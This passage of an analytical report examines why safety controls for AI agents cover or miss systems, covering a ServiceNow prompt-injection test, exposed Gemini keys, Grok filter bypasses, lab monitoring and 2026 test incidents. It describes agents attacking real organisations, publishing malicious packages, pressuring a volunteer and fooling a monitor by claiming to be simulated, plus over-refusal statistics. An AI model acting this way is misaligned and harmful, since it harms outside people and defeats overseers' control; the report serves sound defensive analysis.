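ServiceNow and Google both had rules that automatically spread permissions instead of restrictions, and researchers demonstrated the effect on each.

Companies use ServiceNow to handle support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can pass tasks to one another. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, found that this requires a language model that supports discovery of other agents, and agents that are on the same team and marked as discoverable. All three conditions hold by default, as The Hacker News (2025) also reported. ServiceNow automatically puts agents that a company publishes to the same chat assistant on one team and marks each as discoverable.

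Each new agent therefore adds connections to other agents as well as its own abilities. If Bramley had five agents in a team and published a sixth, the sixth could call on the other five and they could call on it, creating ten new connections that nobody had approved individually. An agent that can only read tickets might then use one that can change records or send email.

Costello tested the risk by hiding instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked a harmless agent to deal with the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied information from another ticket that the attacker couldn't open. ServiceNow's protection against hidden instructions was on throughout, so it covered the agent but didn't detect the attack. The permission check didn't stop the copying either, because agents run with the privileges of the person who starts them, and the administrator was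 allowed to read both tickets.

ServiceNow lets customers separate agents into teams, but they have to set this up themselves, so the new agents are a never-enrolled case. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams and requiring a person to supervise powerful tools. AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such agents, so it has a reason to publicise the risk, but its account of the defaults matches ServiceNow's response. Costello reports no attacks on real customers.

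At Google, old API keys gained access to a new service, Gemini. Programs use these keys to identify themselves to Google's services. For more than a decade, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secret, and developers put them in public web pages. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Gemini accepted the same keys. Anyone who copied one could use it to read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini or run up charges on the owner's account.

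Leon, of Truffle Security, searched millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 publicly exposed API keys that worked with Gemini, including some that belonged to Google. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026), an alert from the Thai government's computer security team, puts the number at 2,863 and says the keys gained access when somebody enabled Gemini's interface in the same Google Cloud project. Google gave no explicit warning of this change.

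Willison (2026) points out in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that the order of events matters. A developer publishes a key for Maps while this is harmless. Later, somebody who is perhaps on another team and unaware of the key enables Gemini in the same project. Neither has made an obvious mistake, but the public key now gives access to private data.

The relevant control, a restriction on which services a key could use, was opt-in. A key without a restriction therefore worked with Gemini as soon as its project had access. This is another case of something never being enrolled in a control, but here it was the key that was overlooked rather than the new service. A security review of Gemini alone would probably have missed the unrestricted key.

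PPC Land reports that Google at first dismissed Leon's findings, then accepted them during the 90 days before publication. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, Gemini now rejects keys without restrictions, and Google planned to stop accepting any standard keys by September 2026. The replacements are tied to service accounts, which are identities for programs. The fix changed the default for old, unrestricted keys from allowing access to denying it, which could break legitimate programs that used such keys with Gemini. Leon's figure counts keys that would have worked for an attacker, not actual thefts.

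### Grok and Replit

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the social network X and through its own app and website. Fortune (2026) reports that in the weeks before 9 January 2026, people used it to create sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. On 9 January, the Grok account announced on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images.

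xAI's restriction on Grok image generation was narrower than its announcement suggested. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found that people could still generate images in the separate Grok app without subscribing. TechSpot adds that, even within X, the change stopped free users only when they asked for an image by publicly replying to the Grok account. They could still edit images through X's website and mobile app. Free users could bypass the check because xAI had put it on only one of several routes to the same feature.

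In mid-January, X announced stricter rules. DW quotes the company as saying it had stopped the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, for both subscribers and free users. X also blocked all users in places where such images are illegal from generating them "via the Grok account and in Grok in X".

The new restriction covered people by default, since it applied to any new user without further action. It was opt-in for places and products, because it applied only in jurisdictions where the images were illegal and only to Grok within X. Matthews (2026) noted that X didn't mention the separate Grok site, and cited a researcher from the nonprofit AI Forensics who could still generate nudity there that Grok on X refused to produce. The site belongs in the never-enrolled class. If both products use the same model, a filter on the model's output would have covered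 both, along with any app that xAI added later.

The harm began before either restriction, so gaps in the restrictions did not cause it, but they allowed some of it to continue. It is unclear how many images people made through the uncovered routes. The site and the app also existed before the control, which X and xAI introduced under public pressure and applied first where the pressure was greatest.

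Replit Agent also caused real harm when it deleted a production database, which holds a live service's data. Wang and colleagues link the incident to default-open systems but don't establish whether a control was supposed to cover the database and missed it. If no such control existed, the incident wasn't a failure of a control's scope. The incident is good evidence that agents need limits on production data, but it can't be classified here.

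### The cases by class

The table puts the two Grok cases first because they are the only ones with documented harm.

| Case | What the control missed | Class | Known harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 9 January 2026 | Other routes to image editing on X, and the separate app | Bypassed | Sexualised images of real people, most of it before the restriction | Stricter rules within X |
| Grok, mid-January 2026 | The separate Grok site | Never enrolled | Same as above | None by 15 January |
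| Cowork and the Compliance API | Desktop sessions for 200 days | Never enrolled, by the vendor | None reported | Transcripts from August 2026 |
| Claude Code and the Compliance API | Sessions through Console keys, other clouds or Claude Code's own cloud | Bypassed | None reported | None so far |
| Copilot "No users" setting, 2025 reports | Agents that employees could still reach | Bypassed or malfunctioned, depending on the account | None reported | Fixed by August 2025, according to Berkowitz |
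| Copilot Studio | Agents that employees built on its website | Bypassed | None reported | Customers switch off the service plan |
| Researcher and Analyst | Two of Microsoft's own agents | Excepted by the vendor | None reported | Customers block each agent |
| ServiceNow | New agents that joined a shared team | Never enrolled | Only in a researcher's test | Clearer documentation, and customers separate the teams |
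| Google API keys | Old public keys after a project enabled Gemini | Never enrolled | Exposure, with no count of thefts | Gemini rejects unrestricted keys |

The number of cases in each class does not show how common that class is, because it also depends on how cases become public. Anthropic and Microsoft documented their own exclusions, security companies looked for flaws relevant to their products, and journalists tested Grok because its images had already caused an outcry. A fault in a log is much less likely to become public, because nobody outside the company can see that records are missing. The table has only one possible malfunction, but this is not evidence that malfunctions are rare.

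Every case also involves a product with many customers. If one company forgets to attach a filter to one of its agents, the mistake is unlikely to be reported publicly, and the company itself may never notice it. The measurements of cloud settings suggest that such mistakes are common, but the table contains no examples of them. It also contains no example of a new agent that a control covered from the first day.

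## Safeguards and test incidents inside AI labs

AI labs use their newest models for training runs, tests and their own programming work before customers get access. A released product's filters and logs may not cover the model at these earlier stages. In 2026, several models attacked real organisations' systems during tests, and the reports that followed disclose more than usual about which controls were missing.

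### Capability thresholds

Labs reserve their strongest safeguards for models that reach a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability such as helping people produce biological weapons. Under an opt-in rule, the safeguards apply once tests show that a model is above the threshold, while a default-covered rule applies them until tests show that it is below. The two rules treat a model differently only when its test results are unclear.

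A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came close to default coverage. Anthropic had to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards before releasing a model unless the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, in which case it could keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

A rule that takes effect when a model crosses a capability threshold works only while tests can rule that capability out. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage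 risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model with an old one is easier than proving that an ability is absent, although "clearly" leaves room for argument about small upgrades.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI has since treated uncertain cases as covered, although the word "reaches" suggests an opt-in rule. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short item for Bloomberg Government, that the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk.

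### OpenAI's precautions with Astra

OpenAI did the same at the Critical level with a model called Astra. For cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, based on a few days of preliminary tests and the opinions of experts.

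Before it had a firmer result, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had put Astra above the threshold, the first model OpenAI had placed there. If OpenAI had required proof first, Astra could have gone without the stricter controls for another 25 days.

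A single case can't show how often such precautions turn out to be unnecessary, but this one illustrates a limit of any threshold rule, since even a cautious lab needs some test results before it becomes worried. Astra existed before those tests and may have had the ability for some time. A rule about training runs would apply earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. These are early guidelines, and OpenAI says it is still working towards fully rigorous documentation.

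### Exceptions for trusted partners

Some people have good reasons to use a model without its safeguards. A security team may want help attacking its own network, and a tester needs to know what the model could do if a criminal removed the filters. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for tiered access. The standard safeguards would apply by default to everyone except users Anthropic had vetted for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their intended use. In April 2026, OpenAI also argued for giving trusted defenders access to advanced tools, as an exception to the default.

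According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its generally released models come with classifiers that block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Cyber evaluators and some early partners use models with those safeguards reduced. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners, runs without them.

Vetting reduces the risk that a partner will misuse the model, but it does not affect what the model does on its own initiative. In the 2026 incidents, the testers were trustworthy, and the agents' own choices caused the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that testing without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The exception to the filter therefore depended on a second control, network isolation, which nobody had checked.

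People can also use an exception by accident. Anthropic is building controls to keep its employees from unintentionally running agents with weaker protections than the company now requires.

### Monitoring of internal use

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI monitored all its own agents before the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest. The table compares the two companies' disclosures.

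| | Before the incidents | By the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal deployments of frontier models and frontier training runs, but not every run that used tools | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools |
| Anthropic | Internal coding agents and some high-risk evaluations, with samples of other evaluations reviewed afterwards | "Most other" internal use of frontier agents as well, with live blocking in high-risk tests and training |

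OpenAI's new rule covers future models automatically, provided someone has established that they are as capable as Sol. Detectors inside the model check all the text it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool calls and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run monitored models, which gives a lab a reason to monitor only the riskiest work.

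Anthropic says it monitors "most" of its internal agents, which means some remain unmonitored, but it doesn't specify which ones. It does acknowledge a gap in an effort to strengthen security that began in April, saying "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by other companies.

OpenAI has since changed its containment as well. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects a model reaching the internet. It also says that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four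 organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring from the inside, so outsiders may soon be able to judge how complete these measures are.

A check that covers everything can also fall short if growth leaves people unable to keep up with its warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic automatically reviewed every environment it used for reinforcement learning, but people had to decide what to do about each one flagged, and new environments arrived faster than they could handle them. In April the company froze changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and allowed each back only after it was repaired and recertified. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

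### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have got online, looking for signs that it had. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text. Six runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations. In the case with the widest reach, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

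Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding, Anthropic believed the environments had no internet connection and told the models so. But the connection was open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environments.

Anthropic concedes that the isolation had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of each environment. Since April it had been setting its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, but that default can't cover machines that another company configures. The change also came too late for a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. That incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an environment from the same partner.

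The first search had missed that case because its method overlooked a set of records that also had internet access. The investigators had searched only the runs they believed were at risk, which repeated the original mistake on a small scale. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

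Anthropic paused cyber tests with outside partners and resumed them under new rules. Test environments now have no internet access by default, apart from a connection to the model itself, and partners must verify this before every evaluation. This verification matters as much as the new default, because Anthropic had thought the environments were already closed. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the agent goes outside its permitted scope. If a test needs internet access, the partner and Anthropic must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that does so.

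Of these controls, the ordinary customer filter might have been enough to stop the incidents. Anthropic tested its controls on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the filter on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three. The automatic safeguards in Claude Code would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case even if it had covered every run, because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation.

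### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident a few days before Anthropic's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

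No control had failed, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The cyber tests were a standing exception, as AISI already used fine-grained network limits in all its other evaluations. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An exception with an expiry date, like those Azure offers, would at least have forced a review.

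AISI's security team spotted an unusual transfer on 28 July through what the report describes as "general monitoring" of traffic leaving all its research systems. AISI had no monitor designed to watch this evaluation. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so general monitoring took up to three days to catch what a dedicated monitor might have blocked at once. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and will require internet access to be "actively justified rather than a default".

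The runs also allow a rough comparison of models under the same permissive conditions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The gap is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found, and most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

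### OpenAI's advice to companies

OpenAI published *Agent security in the enterprise* in August 2026, the same month it admitted the gaps in its own monitoring. This guidance for businesses recommends different arrangements for tools and for agents. Tools should go through a registry and a gateway, so that an agent can't use an unknown tool in production just because it has found one. If an update lets a read-only connection change records, the company should block the new action until its owner has reviewed it. Bramley Freight's approval of a whole MCP server would not meet this recommendation, because the later tool for changing bank details would have worked immediately.

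The guide recommends an inventory of agents that records each one's owner, purpose, access and possible actions. The first step is to identify the agents a company already has, but the guide doesn't explain how to find one that nobody has reported, such as the invoice agent on the analyst's laptop.

The labs had not always met these standards themselves. OpenAI's guide calls instructions alone a weak defence and recommends independent controls on where an agent can send data. Anthropic told the models in its test prompts that they had no internet access, but nothing else prevented them from using it. The guide also recommends reassessing an agent when its abilities or access change, which AISI had failed to do as models became more capable. OpenAI now follows its own advice to block anything new until somebody has reviewed it, since many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved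 them to more secure systems.

Companies may find that last measure harder to copy. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives. A lab can hold back a training run for weeks because its researchers can't easily run a frontier model anywhere else, whereas a company's employee with a credit card can buy access to another model in minutes.

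### Coverage and model behaviour

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this a containment failure and AISI's case an authority failure, because the agents in AISI's case used access they already had for purposes nobody had authorised. Anthropic's incidents fit neither description exactly, since the testers never meant to give the models the access that the models used.

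| Incident | Network isolation | Developer's cyber filters | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four cases) | Intended but missing | Off on purpose | No live monitoring |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Off on purpose | General monitoring only |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Present, but the models got around it | Reduced on purpose | Incomplete across the company |

In five of the six incidents, the agents had an open connection to the internet. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and isolation would presumably have prevented AISI's too. Those five incidents therefore depended on isolation not covering the agents. In the sixth, the agents were isolated, but the isolation was too weak. Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring may have made matters worse. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report that the company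 did not notice its agent's activity for a week, but the report's headline doesn't establish whether a monitor failed to cover the agent or covered it and missed the signs.

All six incidents depended on model behaviour, because an open connection does no harm until an agent misuses it. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Better behaviour would have made these incidents less likely, but at a rate of roughly 30%, even the newer models need to be isolated in every test.

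In five cases, either a closed network or a better-behaved model would have been enough to prevent the incident, so dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. For choosing defaults, it is more useful to know that an organisation can close a network today and check that it is closed, while nobody yet knows how to verify that a model will behave well in a situation its testers did not foresee. Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its own tests before release.

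The published incidents may also be a small part of the total. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) mentions reports that the agent-related breaches under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic could number in the tens of thousands. If most are minor cases of agents using access that was left open, the evidence will point more strongly to gaps in coverage as the main problem. But if most involve agents defeating controls that did reach them, wider coverage alone would have prevented few of them.

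## Outages, overblocking and exceptions when controls apply everywhere

When a safety control fails, it can block every request it covers. A wrong setting in a filter that checks three of a company's forty agents can stop those three, but the same mistake in a filter that checks all forty can stop them all. This risk is the strongest argument against default coverage, and the best evidence for it comes from outages at Google, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. Each outage began in a security or policy check that many requests or machines relied on, though none of these checks was a guardrail for AI agents.

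### Four outages

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check that each incoming request is authorised and within the customer's quota, the amount of a service the customer may use. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout and payments had trouble during the June outage, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May 2025, Google began releasing code for a new quota check, region by region. The code caused no problems at first because no existing policy used it. On 12 June, Google added a policy with some fields left blank by mistake, and its database copied the policy around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

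Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Some large regions took much longer to recover, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read from. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the company's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic between websites and their visitors. One filter uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, so its failure in November 2025 is the closest of the four failures to that of an AI guardrail. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to a change in database permissions that added duplicate entries to the model's settings file, doubling its size. The file went out to every machine on the network,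 where the software failed because the file exceeded a fixed limit on the number of entries.

At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file Cloudflare generated every five minutes was sometimes good and sometimes bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack.

The fault had different effects on Cloudflare's two proxies, the programs that pass requests on to websites. The newer proxy returned errors. The older one let requests through but gave them all a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked large numbers of real visitors. Letting requests past a broken check may not help if a later rule relies on the check's result.

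Cloudflare (2025) had another outage on 5 December, while its engineers were strengthening a firewall against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released the main change gradually. An internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the change, so they switched the tool off, using a system that updates every server within seconds. They expected no effect on customers, but switching the tool off triggered a long-standing bug in the older proxy. Websites that used both this proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules returned errors for almost every request.

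The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an earlier example. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and watches for attacks. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new detection feature expected 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. The first updates to use the feature accepted any value for the last input, so the software never tried to read it. An update on 19 July required a particular value, so the software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024), a bug in the program that validates updates let the faulty one through. The company released it because it relied on earlier testing, trusted that program and had released previous updates successfully.

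| Outage | How fast the fault spread | Extent | Failed open or closed | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Worldwide within seconds | Errors across Google Cloud, Workspace and Security Operations | Closed | Let requests through if a check fails, copy policy data in steps |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Across the network within minutes | Most core traffic, for about three hours | Closed on the newer proxy, open with false scores on the older | Release settings gradually, fall back on the last working file |
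| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Across the network in about a minute | 28% of web traffic, for 25 minutes | Closed | Same as above |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No staged release to slow it | Windows machines that received the update; about 99% of sensors were back after ten days | Neither, because the whole machine crashed | Release updates to small groups first, let customers choose when to take them |

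ThousandEyes' *Internet Report Cloudflare Outage November 18 2025* (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected by the outage. A company could therefore have lost access to its AI models because of a bot filter it didn't know about.

Cloudflare's own security also slowed the repairs. *Code Orange* (2026), the company's account of the work that followed, reports that access controls kept staff from tools they needed during both outages. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human. Cloudflare has since created backup routes into 18 important services and rehearsed using them with more than 200 staff. Because these routes deliberately bypass controls, they need strict limits on who can open them and a record of each use.

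### Smaller failures on Amazon Bedrock

A company can cause a smaller outage of this kind on an AI platform. In Amazon Bedrock, for example, a wrong guardrail address in an enforcement policy stops every model call in the affected accounts. AWS warns that calls will also fail if the enforced guardrail includes automated reasoning checks.

Enforcement can also use up an account's capacity. AWS charges for each enforced guardrail and counts its use against the limits of the account that makes the call. If Bramley Freight's head office enforced a second guardrail on every account, a busy depot's agents would use more of the depot's allowance without making more calls, and the depot might not know why it was running out.

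AWS prevents customers from deleting a guardrail while a policy enforces it, which rules out one cause of outages. Administrators can limit the effect of other mistakes by attaching the policy to a single test account before the whole organisation.

### Wrongful refusals, computing cost and delay

A filter also has drawbacks when it works as intended. The most detailed recent figures are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for conversations where Claude might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

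Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version refused an extra 0.38% of requests and, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, needed 23.7% more computing. The same page reports that a newer system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and needs about 1% more computing.

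Most of the compute savings come from checking in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks every conversation using almost no extra compute. If the probe flags a conversation, a larger classifier checks it too, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. In a month of real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of conversations.

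In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, their paper on the newer system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also compared that system with their own version of the older one. Refusals fell much less in that comparison.

| System | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
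| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Refusals fell by about a third here, compared with the 87% that Anthropic reports, and two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.38% came from an earlier study, so much of the 87% drop may reflect differences in how researchers set up and measured each version. The computation required fell sharply on either comparison. The 0.050% also includes any queries the system correctly flagged, so the share of wrongful refusals may be lower.

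An average refusal rate can hide large differences between users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did, so a biology laboratory would probably see more refusals than a haulage firm.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can matter for agents, which may call a model hundreds of times during one task. If each call had a 0.05% chance of a wrongful refusal, independently of the others, a task with 200 calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one. At 0.38% per call, the chance would be 53%. Refusals probably cluster in tasks on sensitive subjects, so fewer tasks would have one, but those tasks might fail repeatedly.

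Google's figures also show that checking everything needn't be expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a comparably capable model check every conversation could double the cost of running the first model. They instead used a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and used a language model only when the probe's result was uncertain. This cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model every time and made slightly fewer errors, although the difference was within a wide margin of uncertainty. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

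Both companies' figures are for narrow filters. Broader checks still appear to need more computing, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own agents takes 20% extra.

The delay a check adds depends on when it runs. Anthropic's probe runs while the model is writing, so most answers don't have to wait for a second model. Checks that need more preparation can be much slower. For example, Sapien's added about two minutes per task.

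### How overblocking leads to exceptions

People who need an answer will look for a way around a filter that blocks it. According to *Ignite 2025* (Summers, 2025), first responders and healthcare providers told Microsoft that Microsoft 365 Copilot's safety filters blocked sensitive content they needed. Since September 2025, administrators have been able to let users turn off content protection when their duties require it.

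The exception is reasonable, because a paramedic and a person in danger might ask the same question about an overdose, and the filter can't distinguish them from the words alone. It is also fairly narrow, since it applies only to content in Copilot chat and leaves security protections in place. But Microsoft's announcement mentions no end date, so if a nurse moved to the billing department, somebody would have to remember to remove the permission.

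Exceptions like this one can eventually cancel the advantage of default coverage. A hospital that exempted every agent used by doctors and nurses could easily exceed the 17.5% limit from the earlier count of unguarded additions.

Developers can avoid making some exceptions by correcting the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind Anthropic's first classifiers, describes early experiments in which researchers identified harmless topics that a classifier tended to refuse, then retrained it with those topics as examples of acceptable requests. This reduced wrongful refusals without exempting anyone from the filter. Retraining is less useful when the same question is acceptable from one person and worrying from another. Kramár and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in cybersecurity, where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary network defense work.

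### Covering everything and changing everything at once

Most of the damage in the four outages came from changing everything at once. A control can cover every agent while its updates roll out to a few agents at a time. Wrongful refusals come from the coverage itself, because a filter applied to work it doesn't suit would keep blocking that work even if nobody changed a setting. The lockout of Cloudflare's staff is also a reason not to cover everything, or at least not to cover the repair tools without giving staff another way in.

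Opt-in would not have prevented the outages. CrowdStrike's customers had chosen to install Falcon, and one update still crashed their machines. The December outage at Cloudflare affected only websites that used its managed firewall rules, but enough sites used them to account for much of the 28%. Opt-in limits an outage to those who enrolled, so it protects best against a faulty control when few people have enrolled.

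In a *staged rollout*, a change goes to a small group first and spreads only if nothing breaks. This would probably have limited all four outages if it had covered data and settings as well as code. Google had released its new code in stages, but the code was harmless until the policy with blank fields arrived everywhere at once. Testing CrowdStrike's detection feature on a small group in March would likewise have missed the fault, because the crash required the July update.

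Cloudflare now rolls out most settings changes in stages, using a system that monitors for errors and automatically reverses bad changes. The company expects that a repeat of the November fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic. The system can't prevent every mistake, and work on the programme itself caused an outage on 20 February, which Cloudflare (2026) traces to code that engineers wrote to replace a risky manual step.

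The main drawback of a staged rollout is that protection arrives later. If Bramley wants a new payment check on 40 agents, it might start with 2, add 8 after a day and add the other 30 two days after that. A broken check would stop 2 agents instead of 40, but the average agent would wait about two and a half days for a working one. That is far less than the month assumed earlier for opt-in enrolment, and agents created after the rollout would have the check from the start. A company under attack may not be able to wait that long. Cloudflare's instant system lets it react quickly to threats, but the company has concluded that changes rarely need to be deployed so fast.

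A control in audit-only mode records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% this way, by running the classifier on a month of real traffic before relying on it. Summers describes a similar simulation mode for a set of security settings that Microsoft recommends. In a hospital, a few weeks of records would probably have shown, before a paramedic needed an urgent answer, that the filter would block paramedics' questions.

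Audit-only mode would have done little to prevent the outages, because the software failed while reading a file or applying a rule, whether or not it was going to block anything. The tool that Cloudflare switched off in December was itself a kind of audit-only mode, which engineers used to test new firewall rules before customers got them. It ran inside the same software that handled live traffic, so a problem with the test also affected customers. Sending a copy of the traffic to separate machines would avoid this, but it costs more.

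An end date can stop a temporary exception from becoming permanent, though it has no effect on an outage. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months. If Anthropic had recorded this as an exception with a 90-day limit, somebody would have had to renew it three times. Without such a record, only comparing the filter's records with the actual traffic could have revealed the gap.

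An expiry date can also cause a wrongful refusal. If a paramedic's exception ended in the middle of a night shift, the filter would return while they were still working. The system should warn a manager in advance and make renewal quick. For a permanent need like the paramedic's, a better approach is to tie the exception to the job, so that it ends when the person changes roles.

Each control needs its own failure behaviour. Google plans to change Service Control so that it can still handle requests when one of its checks fails. This is sensible for quota checks, because the worst likely result is that some customers exceed their quotas for a while. It would be dangerous for authorisation checks, which Service Control also performs, because people without permission might reach private data.

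Cloudflare has a partial answer to Massacci's question of how to choose between failing open and failing closed. Its systems first try to keep using the last settings that worked, which it calls "fail stale". If there are none, the choice depends on whether reduced service would be better than no service. In November, using the last working file would have kept the bot filter running on slightly old information and avoided the outage.

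Agents need a stricter test, because one unchecked action can do lasting damage. If Bramley's permission check broke, the firm could reasonably let agents look up parcels but should hold all refunds. Falling back on old settings would help only if the check was still running. Any control that fails open, letting actions through when it breaks, also needs an alarm, because an attacker could break it on purpose to bypass it.

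### When opt-in is the better choice

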